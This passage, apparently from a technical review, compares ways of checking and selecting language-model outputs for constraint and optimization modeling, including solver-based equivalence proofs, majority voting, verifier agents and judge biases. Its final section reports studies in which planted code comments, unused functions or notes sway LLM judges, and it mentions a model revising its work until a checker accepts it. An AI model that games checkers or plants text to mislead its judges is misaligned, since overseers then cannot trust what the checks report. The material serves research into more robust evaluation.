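For constraint problems, two correct models may return different solutions, so the system should check whether each solution obeys the rules instead of trying to decide which one is right. The dispute is settled if one of them breaks a rule.

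### Asking a second judge about the complaint

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language can't be checked by running them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that writes such proofs and checks them with a trained verifier. A further step, *meta-verification*, checks the verifier's findings "to largely reduce hallucinated issues", which are faults that the verifier reports but the proof does not contain. A false complaint matters more here than in a single review, because the system also uses its verdicts to label difficult new proofs and trains the verifier on those labels without human annotation. A false complaint that survives could teach the verifier to repeat it.

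Huang and Yang's 2025 pipeline for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad combines repeated verification with a review of the verifier's bug reports. The review matters because false reports add up over repeated checks. Suppose a proof must pass five checks in a row, and each check wrongly finds a fault in 10% of correct proofs. Only 59% of correct proofs would pass. If a reviewer dismisses three quarters of the false reports, 88% pass. The reviewer will sometimes dismiss real faults too, but in this example the harm is small compared with the gain in correct proofs. If each check catches a given wrong proof 60% of the time and the reviewer upholds 90% of those reports, the proof's chance of passing all five checks rises from 1.0% to 2.1%.

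These figures assume that the checks and reviews err independently. If the reviewer is the same language model as the verifier and shares its misreading, it will uphold the false report every time. A review works best against careless mistakes, such as a claim that a proof skipped a case it covers, because the reviewer can check the relevant passage.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, tested this kind of review by having a language model compare 1,452 optimization models with their problem statements line by line. It reported faults in 410 of the 576 models whose answers were wrong, but also in 373 of the 876 whose answers were right. The language model then revised the models it had criticized, and the system kept the 231 revisions that passed formal checks and a second review. Of these, 134 replaced a version that already had the correct answer. Among the 231, the number of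 correct answers still rose from 134 to 174, so these checks let through more good changes than harmful ones. Some of the complaints about the 134 may have been justified, since a faulty optimization model can reach the right answer.

Some complaints can be tested without another judge. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a program assigned five construction companies to five stores at a total cost of 34. Opt-Verifier, a system that uses language models to judge such answers, criticized the assignment and proposed an alternative, which it also priced at 34. The costs it listed were 4, 9, 12, 6 and 6, which add up to 37. The judgment took five language-model calls, but adding up the listed costs was enough to refute it. A system that asks critics for alternatives in a fixed format can automatically test them against the listed costs and rules.

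### Asking for a proof

ORSMT itself tries to replace opinions about optimization models with proofs. It uses an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. A language model has usually produced both a written mathematical model and a program meant to implement it. ORSMT translates both into one exact notation, then asks the solver for three things:

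- a solution that the written model allows and the program forbids;
- a solution that the program allows and the written model forbids;
- two solutions that the written model and the program rank differently.

If the solver proves that no such example exists, and both versions have at least one solution, the two versions define the same problem. This proof covers every possible solution for the given data, whereas a checker examines only the one the solver returned. If the solver finds an example, it shows where the two versions disagree.

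One problem concerned how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited supplies of wood and steel. The written model required at least as many planes as boats, but the program required at least as many boats as planes. Both had the same best solution, 89 trains and nothing else, with the correct value of 623. ReLoop, a system that tests such programs by running them, accepted the result. The solver showed that the model and program differed by finding a plan with one plane and no boats, which the model allows and the program forbids. This did not show which version the user wanted, because that depends on the problem statement.

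Two versions can therefore be certified because they agree, even though both are wrong. Another problem asked for the cheapest mix of four tour packages that met two capacity limits and two minimum standards of quality. The written model and the program both omitted the quality standards, and the written model also lacked one capacity limit. Restoring that limit made the two versions match, so ORSMT certified them. Both versions offered no packages, at a cost of 0, while the cheapest plan that met the standards cost 16,300.

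This was common. Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT on 18,204 outputs, one from each of six Qwen2.5 models for each of 3,034 problems. Repairs raised the share of outputs whose written model and program matched from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share with a correct answer rose only from 27.1% to 40.2%. More than half of the matched outputs were still wrong after repair.

ORSMT can also check both versions against the problem statement, but a person or program must first turn each sentence into a formal requirement. In a separate audit of 654 pairs, the system certified all the requirements for 293 and could not decide for 232. It found a violation of a stated requirement in 54. In the remaining 75, only symmetry-breaking constraints in the reference models were violated. If the system had treated those constraints as requirements, it would have rejected acceptable models.

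The method is also limited to linear constraints and objectives, or ones it can rewrite in that form, and it requires a mapping between the variables in the two versions. With a ten-second limit, it reached a decision on 94.6% of the 3,034 problems, but on only four of the 14 whose models had at least 1,000 constraints.

CP-SynC could borrow the central test without the rest of the system, since it already runs a constraint solver. Let C be the candidate's constraints and r a rule that a critic says is missing. The system asks the solver for a solution to

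```
C together with (not r)
```

Suppose a critic complains that the N-Queens model never compares the first queen's column with the last queen's, and proposes adding `col[1] != col[n]`. The system searches for a board that the model allows but the new rule would forbid. It finds none, because the model already requires all columns to differ, so it can dismiss the complaint. Another critic proposes requiring the first queen to be in the left half of the board. On a 4 × 4 board, the same search returns 3, 1, 4, 2, which puts the first queen in column 3. A judge then only has to decide whether the problem statement forbids that board, which is a much narrower question than whether the whole model is correct.

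This test can dismiss a justified complaint if the input is too small. The earlier N-Queens model checks diagonals only between neighboring columns, so a critic would be right to demand the missing comparisons. On a 4 × 4 board, however, the search would find no solution that fails those comparisons, though it would find one on a 5 × 5 board. A system should therefore run the search on several inputs before it rejects a complaint. A timeout doesn't prove that no such solution exists.

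### Trying checkers on known answers

A system can also test a checker in advance by running it on solutions known to be correct and solutions known to be wrong. This gives estimates of how often the checker rejects correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones, and both rates are needed to weigh its verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues tested four ways to compare optimization models. They changed existing models in ways that altered the problem, such as dropping a constraint or changing a coefficient, and in harmless ways, such as renaming variables or repeating a constraint. The results show why a test needs both kinds of change. The table counts undecided cases as failures.

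| Method of comparison | Changed problems detected | Equivalent models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the best values | 55.7% | 77.9% |
| Compare the structure of the models | 100.0% | 36.6% |
| Look for a difference at one sampled point | 50.9% | 99.7% |
| Look for a difference at four sampled points | 76.0% | 99.5% |

Comparing structure would look perfect if it were tested only on the changed problems. Sampling a single point misses half of the changes, but it would look nearly perfect if tested only on the equivalent models. Of the 640 deliberate changes, 67 left the problem the same, for example because another constraint already implied the one removed. Anyone who makes wrong examples by damaging correct ones therefore needs to confirm that the results are wrong. Otherwise, a checker that rightly accepts a result that is still correct will appear to have missed an error.

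Individual checkers need to be tested the same way. For N-Queens on a 4×4 board, a small set of known answers could include [2, 4, 1, 3], which is correct, [1, 2, 3, 4], which breaks the diagonal rule, and [2, 4, 1, 30], which places a queen off the board. The checker that numbers rows from 0 to 3 fails this test because it rejects the correct answer. Ideally, each wrong answer should break only one rule. Otherwise, a checker that omits one rule could still reject the answer for breaking another, and the omission would go unnoticed.

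A new problem has no answer key, but it may come with a worked example, and a small version may be easy to solve by hand or by trying every possibility. These known answers should come from the user or an exhaustive search, because the language model may misread the problem the same way the checker did. Even one correct example can expose a numbering mistake that two of three checkers share, which voting among them could not fix.

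A developer needs many solved problems to estimate the checkers' error rates. If a language model's checkers wrongly reject none of 30 correct solutions, each from a different problem, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence). Using 30 solutions to one problem would provide much less information, because a checker that reads that problem correctly will probably accept them all. The estimate applies only to similar problems and to the same language model and prompt, and it can't show whether the checker has misread the current problem.

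## Whether critique and voting select better than a plain count

Counting identical answers takes almost no computation once the candidates exist, so critics and checkers are worth their extra calls only if they choose better than a count. Song and Cohen tested this by removing parts of CP-SynC. In the simplest version with several candidates, three modeling agents write constraint models and repair them until they pass the hard gates, and the system returns the most common solution. A second version adds the checkers, which can prompt further repairs, and returns the candidate that passes the most of them. A third replaces the count with selection agents but gives them no checker results. The full system uses both the checkers and the selection agents.

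Song and Cohen ran this comparison with only two of their five language models to limit API costs. All figures are percentages of the 100 problems, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Qwen3-Next: accuracy | coverage | gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: accuracy | coverage | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no repair | 47.7 | | | 22.0 | | |
| One candidate, up to four repairs | 69.0 | | | 41.3 | | |
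| Three candidates, counting solutions | 78.0 | 86.3 | 8.3 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 5.7 |
| Three candidates, checkers | 77.7 | 83.7 | 6.0 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 2.3 |
| Three candidates, selection agents | 78.7 | 84.3 | 5.6 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 2.0 |
| Full system | 82.3 | 83.0 | 0.7 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 1.3 |

Neither checkers nor selection agents helped much alone. With Qwen3-Next, checkers alone changed accuracy by −0.3 points compared with counting, selection agents alone by +0.7, and the two together by +4.3. With Gemini, the changes were −0.6, +0.7 and +2.7. If the gain is real, it comes from the combination. Song and Cohen think the selection agents use the checker results but discount the ones that look faulty. Counting passed checks can't discount faulty results, and without checkers the agents have only the code and the solutions to judge from.

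Most of the improvement over a single unrepaired candidate came from steps simpler than critique and voting. With Qwen3-Next, repair added 21.3 points, and writing three candidates and counting their solutions added another 9.0. With Gemini, repair added 19.3 points and the three-candidate count added another 23.0. Gemini probably gained more from extra candidates because it made frequent syntax errors.

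### How the gap closed

Song and Cohen say the full system nearly closes the gap between accuracy and coverage. The gap did shrink, but it can shrink because accuracy rises or because coverage falls:

```
reduction in gap  =  accuracy gained  +  coverage lost

Qwen3-Next:   7.6  =  4.3  +  3.3
Gemini:       4.4  =  2.7  +  1.7
```

With both language models, about two fifths of the reduction in the selection gap came from lower coverage, which doesn't benefit the user. A system that generates only one candidate, for example, has no selection gap because there is nothing to choose between.

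The lost coverage could come from the revisions that faulty checkers prompt, but another comparison suggests that chance could also explain it. The version with selection agents and no checkers writes and repairs its candidates exactly as the counting version does, yet its coverage was 2.0 points lower with Qwen3-Next and 3.0 points lower with Gemini. Selection agents can't change a candidate, but they can trigger a restart by voting for none of them. Unless restarts explain the difference, coverage in these tests varies by two or three points by chance.

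The full system was better than a plain count at choosing among its candidates. When at least one candidate was correct, counting returned a correct one about 90% of the time with Qwen3-Next and 92% with Gemini, while the full system did so 99% and 98% of the time.

It is unclear how reliable the accuracy gain is, because Song and Cohen report no confidence intervals. Suppose two versions get different results on ten of the 100 problems, and one version is right on seven of those ten. It leads by four points, but fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Averaging three runs reduces random variation in the model's output, but the test still has only 100 problems. The four versions with three candidates do rank in the same order with both language models, which is some evidence for the gain.

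The comparison also doesn't hold the number of calls constant. The full system makes at least six more calls than counting does, and those calls could have been used to generate more candidates. In Song and Cohen's separate test of restarts, Gemini reached about 66% by writing one candidate at a time, with at most 45 calls for writing and repair. The full system reached 67.0% with at most 30 such calls, plus those for checkers and votes. That test still used the checkers to decide when to stop, so it is better evidence about the value of having three candidates at once than about the value of checking.

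Song and Cohen did not test a version in which the selection agents see the checker results but those results do not trigger repairs. This would separate the help that checkers give in choosing an answer from the harm they may do to the candidates.

### Voting on disaster-response workflows

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much less favorable picture of judges in a different kind of planning. It uses a benchmark with 26 specialized tools for tasks such as flood mapping and damage assessment. Each candidate is a workflow that lists the tools to run and where each one gets its inputs. The tools are not run. Instead, a program removes differences in notation, and a workflow counts as correct if it then matches one approved by experts.

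GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B each planned 183 tasks, with about 30 or more calls per task. Different prompts, search methods and repeated runs produced 11 pools of candidate workflows. For each pool, the researchers recorded whether it contained a correct workflow, whether that workflow passed a set of structural checks, and whether it got the most votes when they counted identical workflows.

The structural checks tested whether each tool existed, had all its inputs, and used only the outputs of earlier steps. They rejected every candidate that failed, about 7% of 45,246, and none of the rejected candidates was correct. They changed the winner in 16 of 2,013 cases, six times from wrong to right and never from right to wrong. CP-SynC's checkers reject correct solutions far more often, probably because they have to interpret the problem statement. The structural checks only compare a workflow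 with interfaces that people had already written down.

The losses occurred in the vote count, which missed an available correct workflow on 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks in each pool. A wrong workflow won outright in 265 of the 289 cases across all pools, and the other 24 were ties.

In one task, the model had to generate a high-resolution image, then separately find objects and landslides in it. The correct workflow sends the image to both tools. A common wrong workflow sends the object tool's output to the landslide tool, which needs an image. It passes the structural checks because the connection has the right form. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini produced this wrong workflow 25 times out of 32 and the correct one 7 times. Under another prompt, it produced the correct one 29 times and this wrong one once.

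Sampling more workflows increased coverage but not accuracy. With the second prompt's settings, going from eight to 32 calls per task raised the number of tasks with a correct candidate from 143 to 153, but the number answered correctly by majority vote stayed at 131.

### Whether the winning workflows were really wrong

Exact matching can mark a sound workflow wrong, for example if it lists two independent steps in a different order. To find out how often this happened, Chen and colleagues audited 60 of the outright losses, ten from each of six pools. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled the differences first, and three people then checked every label. Of the 60 winners, 35 used a wrong tool, 22 passed information between steps incorrectly, and only three were harmless reorderings.

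The three people agreed with every label, but they had seen the model's answers before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent labels would have been. Still, a separate program that detects reordered steps found the same three cases, and only a great many labeling mistakes could explain these losses.

Chen and colleagues ran ordinary sampling with Qwen3.5-9B twice. On 25 tasks, the vote chose a wrong workflow in both runs even though a correct one was among the samples. On 24 of those tasks, the same wrong workflow won both times, so drawing another set of samples would have corrected almost none of these errors.

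Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o-mini more than Qwen. With Qwen, ordinary sampling and the alternative prompt both selected a wrong workflow on 15 tasks in the first run, and on 14 of them it was the same workflow. With GPT-4o-mini, the alternative prompt selected a wrong workflow on 22 tasks, and ordinary sampling selected the same one on only five of them. CP-SynC's reworded problem statements may likewise make samples less likely to agree on a wrong answer with some models but not others.

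### A verifier that overruled the vote

In nine of the pools, counting missed 231 available correct workflows. Of these, 181 were among the three most popular candidates, so a good judge could have recovered them. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the task, the three most popular workflows in random order and the full specifications of the relevant tools, but not the vote counts.

On those 181 cases, GPT-4o chose the correct workflow 90 times. Random choice would have been right about 66 times, so the verifier had some ability to tell the workflows apart. But in deployment, nobody knows in advance which votes are wrong. When GPT-4o decided every task with at least two different workflows, it corrected the same 90 errors but overturned 175 correct choices. Accuracy fell in eight of the nine pools, and the drop was statistically significant in four.

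The effect of letting a judge overrule a vote depends on how often the vote is already right. Let W be the number of cases where the vote is wrong but the judge has a correct candidate to choose, and R the number where the vote is right. If the judge corrects a share f of the first group and overturns a share b of the second, the number of correct answers changes by

```
f W  −  b R
```

There were 181 wrong votes (W) and 638 right ones (R). GPT-4o corrected 49.7% of the wrong votes but overturned 27.4% of the right ones, for a net loss of 85 right answers. At the same correction rate, it would have broken even if it had overturned about 14% of the right votes.

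One remedy is to let the verifier intervene only in close votes. Chen and colleagues defined the margin as the difference between the top two vote counts, divided by all valid votes. With the best limit they found, a margin of 0.15, the verifier corrected 31 errors and created 27, a net gain of four among 1,647 cases. However, they had chosen the limit using those same cases. When they chose it on some runs and tested it on another, the verifier corrected 38 errors and created 39 in total.

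The limit removed most of the harm because most of the overturned choices had large margins. There was still no reliable gain because the verifier performed worst when margins were small. GPT-4o overturned 43% of the correct choices where the margin was below 0.1, compared with about 25% where it was at least 0.5. The tasks that divide the candidates seem to be hard for the verifier too.

These results show that a judge can beat random choice on the hard cases and still make the whole system worse. They come from one older model making a single judgment without running anything, so a stronger verifier, or one that sees the vote counts, might do better.

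### Many verifiers with narrow tasks

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, got better results by using many judges. Each judge answers true or false about one aspect of a candidate, such as its mathematics, logic or use of units. Each also follows its own method, such as checking every step or testing edge cases. The system returns the candidate with the most approvals. No judge has to choose between candidates, and a candidate can win even if several judges reject it.

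The researchers wrote 20 such verifiers, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. They kept the combination that worked best on validation questions from each field, then tested it on 16 candidate answers per question. They compared the method with a plain count for eight answer-writing models on four test sets. It won 25 of the 32 comparisons, lost six and tied one.

The gains depended strongly on the model writing the answers. Averaged equally over the four test sets, selecting by approvals scored higher than counting by 8.0 points for Mistral-7B, 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and only 0.2 for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o, it scored 1.2 points lower on average and did not beat counting on any test set. The verifiers were weaker than GPT-4o, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same verifiers were also weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro and still produced a gain of 2.8 points.

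CP-SynC uses one language model for everything, so the closest comparison is with a model that verifies its own answers. Lifshitz and colleagues compare the results of this self-verification with the accuracy of a single answer, and most look like clear improvements. They look less clear when compared with the results of a plain count.

| Test set | Gemini 1.5 Flash: counting | own verifiers | best verifiers from both models | GPT-4o-mini: counting | own verifiers | best verifiers from both models |
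|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.0% | 59.0% | 66.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 63.3% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 63.7% | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 43.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| HumanEval | 79.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

Selecting answers with a model's own verifiers beat a plain count by an average of 0.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. These differences are negligible on test sets of only 100 to 300 questions. Using verifiers from both models raised Gemini's average gain to 3.4 points but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's.

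Variety among the verifiers also helped. Lifshitz and colleagues compared a varied set of verifiers with the same number of calls to the single best verifier on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The varied set did better in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was large. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55% on GPQA with the best verifier repeated and 49% with the varied set.

Every verifier judges every candidate, so 16 candidates and five verifiers would need 80 judgments. Lifshitz and colleagues found that when few model calls were available, it worked better to generate more candidates and pick the most common answer. When many calls were available, selection by verifiers did better. On MATH, with 256 answers per question from Gemini 1.5 Flash, picking the most common answer levelled off at around 61% accuracy, while the verifiers reached 69%.

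### Choosing a candidate or solving the problem again

A strong judge can outperform a plain count without being good at judging, because it may solve the problem itself and pick the candidate that agrees with its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates judging from solving by running the same judge with and without the candidates. The *selection increment* is the judge's accuracy with the candidates minus its accuracy without them.

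Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions about long videos eight times each, and a second model viewed frames from the video and chose an answer. On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions, the most common answer was right for 58.9% of questions, and at least one of the eight was right for 78.8%.

| Judge | Alone | With the candidates | Selection increment, in points | Compared with counting, in points |
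|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Seeing the candidates improved the weakest judge the most over its own answers, but it still did much worse than the plain count. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, improved the least and beat the plain count. A large improvement over a judge's own answers is therefore no evidence that a system should use that judge.

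On TempCompass, a set of questions about how events unfold in time, Muse beat the plain count by 7.9 points, its largest margin. But it scored about a point higher still when it answered without seeing the eight candidate answers. The whole gain therefore came from using a better model, and the system didn't need the candidates.

A strong judge did not always help either. On VRBench, where the count was right 91% of the time, Muse scored 3.3 points below the count and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.6 below. On another set, where the count was right about 73% of the time, neither judge's accuracy differed significantly from the count's, and *Selecting or Solving?* does not explain why. When Qwen3.5-27B judged its own candidates on Video-Holmes, it scored 58.95% against the count's 58.90%. On TempCompass, it agreed with the most common answer 95% of the time, so it had little chance to improve on the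 count.

Judges sometimes returned an answer that no candidate had given. Most studies count such an answer as a successful selection if it is right. When the researchers counted it as an error, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on Video-Holmes fell from 3.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Muse's lead on TempCompass fell to about four points. In CP-SynC, the selection agents can only pick a numbered candidate, so they can't return a new answer. They could still be solving the problem first and then looking for the constraint model that matches, and Song and Cohen's experiment can't show whether they are.

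The same question applies to agents that act one step at a time. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each step of a computer task and a stronger model choose which to carry out. The success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2% when Qwen3.6-35B proposed eight actions per step, and from 73.3% to 77.9% when K2-Horizon-375B proposed four. The systems used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as one model working alone.

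Bhandari and colleagues didn't compare their selection method with a vote. Their selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solve more than 80% of the same tasks on their own, according to results obtained with other software. Having the selector solve the tasks itself might therefore have worked better, although it could cost more if the selector is the more expensive model.

### Repairing one line of work or starting several

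*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* compares repair with repeated sampling, using the same testing tools for both. The agent starts with a working constraint model and tries to write one that finds better solutions in the same time. It writes a variant, tests it on three small instances, and uses the results to repair it or try another idea. Once it has five valid variants, it picks one.

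The alternative is to ask the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for several variants in separate calls with no feedback. The system then tests them all in the same way and keeps the valid one that does best on the three instances. The table shows how many of 150 new instances the chosen variant improved.

| Method | Instances improved |
|---|---|
| One variant, no feedback | 64 |
| Best of five separate variants | 101 |
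| Agent with feedback and repair | 102.8 on average |
| Best of ten separate variants | 110 |
| Best of 20 separate variants | 106 |
| Perfect choice among the 20 | 128 |

With about the same number of variants, repair gave no clear advantage. The agent's total varied by about six instances from run to run, so the differences among the four middle rows could all be chance. Picking a better variant among those already written would have helped more. No real system could make the perfect choice in the last row, because it uses the results on the new instances, but it shows that results on three small instances often failed to identify the best variant.

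The agent typically needed only six attempts to get five valid variants, so most variants worked the first time and repair had little to fix here. Repair had more to fix in Song and Cohen's tests, where Qwen3-Next's first candidate was right less than half the time. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* predicts that repair will be more valuable on harder models, where even 20 separate attempts might include no valid one.

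The two systems' tests also differ in how reliable they are. The agent had the original constraint model, so it could check a variant's solution against the original's constraints. In 1,500 test runs, no chosen variant returned a solution that broke one. CP-SynC has only its generated checkers, which makes both repair and selection harder.

Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they examined the source of an apparent benefit of tree search. With GPT-4o-mini, a tree-search method found a correct workflow for 153 tasks, compared with 139 for ordinary sampling. But the tree-search method also used a different prompt, and ordinary sampling with that prompt found a correct workflow for 154 tasks.

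### Why the results differ

The number of candidates affects which errors remain after a count. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. With three candidates, at least one is correct 78.4% of the time, but a count with random tie-breaking returns a correct one only 49.6% of the time, mainly because a single correct candidate ties with two different wrong ones. A judge that can recognize the correct candidate could gain almost 29 percentage points over the count. With 32 candidates, the count would almost always be right, because only the correct answers agree with each other.

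When a large vote is wrong, it is usually because the model often makes the same mistake. A judge that shares the mistake won't correct it, and one that makes other mistakes will overturn some of the many votes that were right. A judge can therefore improve on the count more easily with CP-SynC's three candidates than with Chen and colleagues' 32 workflows. Correct constraint models can also split the vote by returning different solutions, as in the N-Queens example, while correct workflows nearly always match because each task has one reference answer.

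The formula for overruling a vote shows how accurate CP-SynC's selection must have been. With Qwen3-Next, counting chose a correct candidate on 78.0% of problems and missed one on 8.3%. If the full system had chosen from the same candidates, it could have overturned only about 5% of counting's correct choices and still gained 4.3 points, even if it had corrected every miss. In the workflow study, GPT-4o overturned 27% of correct choices. In Song and Cohen's own tests, Qwen3-Next's critiques rejected 73% of correct constraint models when given them one at a time. If the gain is real, comparing candidates and having checker results must have made Qwen3-Next much more accurate than that figure suggests.

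The kind of evidence available probably explains part of this contrast. CP-SynC's selection agents receive a solution that a solver found and the results of programs that tested it, while GPT-4o had only descriptions of tools that never ran. The video judges could re-examine the evidence, but Phi-3.5-Vision interpreted it too poorly to benefit. In CP-SynC, selection agents without checker results gained only 0.7 points with either language model, about what Lifshitz and colleagues' self-verifying models gained over counting.

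How good a method looks also depends on the baseline. Self-verification looks useful compared with a single answer, but nearly useless compared with a plain count over 16 answers. Muse looks like an excellent selector compared with a count, but not compared with the answers it produces itself. A fair test for constraint models would apply counting, selection agents and the two kinds of evidence to the same stored candidates. As a further comparison, it would use the judges' calls to generate extra candidates instead. The test would need several hundred problems to detect a gain of four points reliably.

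## Judges misled by order, style or planted text

A judge should assess only whether a candidate is correct, but language-model judges are also influenced by a candidate's position in the list, its length, the claims in its comments, and whether it contains a mistake they would make themselves. These effects are often accidental and may help a correct candidate as easily as a wrong one. They do more harm when someone writes a candidate to influence the judge, or when a model keeps revising its work until a checker accepts it.

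### The order of the candidates

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave judges pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one wrong, in both orders. Swapping the order changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second answer, Qwen3-32B favored different positions depending on the task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias.

Order bias matters more when a judge has to make several comparisons. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B, two open-weight models, were about equally accurate on single pairs of programs (72.9% and 72.4%). In a harder test on programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a correct program had to beat every wrong one in a set of five. This happened 29.9% of the time with AceReason as the judge and 37.2% with Qwen. Jiang and colleagues say the gap is probably due to AceReason's order bias.

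Whether a judge favors the first or second answer can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockout tournaments in which several judges voted on each pair of answers. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, GPT-5-mini picked the first answer in 35% of comparisons between GPT-5.2's answers, but in 68% of comparisons between Qwen3-8B's. A correction calibrated on one model's answers could therefore make the bias worse on another's.

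Like CP-SynC's selection agents, the judge in *Replacing Training with Memory* (Jeong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) read a whole list when choosing among eight database queries. Given the same queries in two different orders, it picked the same one only 19.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random choice. Many of the changed choices probably didn't affect the result, because the eight queries typically gave only about two different results.

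Renumbering the candidates may not remove order bias. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists favored early options even when the numbering ran backwards. Order effects can also be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a study outside programming, a judge ranked five responses at a time. It ranked a response first 17.9% to 22.4% of the time, depending on the response's position, compared with the 20% expected without bias.

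Judging candidates one at a time prevents their order from affecting the result, but the order of the scoring criteria can still affect it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed order of criteria to rankings made with a balanced mix of orders. Even for the judge with the least average bias, the top-ranked response differed between the two in 21% to 38% of cases.

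### What shuffling gains and costs

Shuffling the candidate answers separately for each judge makes the judges less likely to share errors caused by order, so a majority vote can correct more of them. Suppose a judge picks the correct one of two answers 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 70%. If three otherwise independent judges all see the same order, their majority is right 97.2% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 73.6% on average. If each judge gets its own random order, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time with a shared order and 90% with separate random orders.

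This kind of shuffling needs no extra model calls when several judges already read the list, but asking each judge twice takes more calls. Guan and Du had every judge compare each pair in both orders and chose at random when the two verdicts disagreed. With eight candidates and five judges, a tournament run this way takes 70 calls, compared with 40 if each judge approves or rejects each candidate. Each of the 70 calls also contains two answers, so the tournament can use up to about four times as much input text.

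More consistent choices aren't always more accurate. Jeong and colleagues combined rankings from several orders, which took about four times as many calls as using a single order. On one set of queries, accuracy stayed at 72.23%. Adding a second model to settle close cases raised it to 72.62%.

### Comments, length and names in code

Comments in a program are notes for human readers and don't affect what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether comments affect judges. For each of five programming languages, they collected 200 correct and 200 wrong programs that people had written for contests, and removed the original comments. They then added one misleading feature at a time and asked judges whether each program was correct.

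The table shows the results for Python. The first figure in each cell is the false-rejection rate and the second is the false-acceptance rate.

| Added comment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% / 36.9% | 35.8% / 19.3% | 51.0% / 16.5% |
| The code is correct | 7.8% / 49.0% | 17.2% / 34.7% | 16.7% / 41.9% |
| The author is inexperienced | 20.4% / 29.0% | 46.8% / 13.2% | 50.5% / 15.1% |
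| A wrong description of the task | 39.5% / 17.5% | 51.3% / 14.5% | 75.5% / 7.0% |

The comments mostly made the judges more lenient or stricter, and did little to help them tell correct programs from wrong ones. Comparing candidates side by side cancels this shift only if every candidate has a similar comment. If only one candidate has a comment, that comment can decide the vote. Modest or inaccurate comments can therefore lead judges to reject correct programs even when nobody is trying to mislead them, for example when a model leaves an outdated description above code it has since repaired.

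Lengthening a program with one unused function had no consistent effect on the judges, but adding eight made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. Its false-rejection rate on Python fell from 20.3% to 10.7%, while its false-acceptance rate rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. Replacing the variable names with random 24-letter strings also made Gemini more lenient, although the programs became harder for a person to read. It then accepted 48.2% of the wrong programs.

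These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. A later experiment suggests that text outside the code can mislead judges too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left pairs of candidates unchanged but added notes to the judge's instructions, such as a claim that one candidate came from a famous system or was a refined version of the other. The notes raised accuracy when they favored the correct candidate and lowered it when they favored the wrong one. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came in choosing between software tests, where a note about attractive formatting and trivia lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

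Removing comments prevents them from misleading a judge, but ordinary comments can also help it understand the code. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 12 judges averaged 71.4% accuracy with each model's full response, including its explanation. They averaged 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed. The effect varied by judge, and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without comments (79.3%) than with them (78.0%). Losing about a percentage point of accuracy on average seems acceptable if misleading comments are likely. Unusual names or unused functions could still mislead a judge after the comments are removed.

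Another defense is to make the judge write test cases before it gives a verdict. When Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini, the average effect of the misleading features on wrong programs fell from 8.4 points to 4.1. But on the original Python programs, false rejections rose from 20.3% to 36.2%, and overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Gemini reasoned about its tests but didn't run them. If the concern is losing correct candidates, this defense is probably worse than the bias it reduces.

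### A model's preference for its own answers

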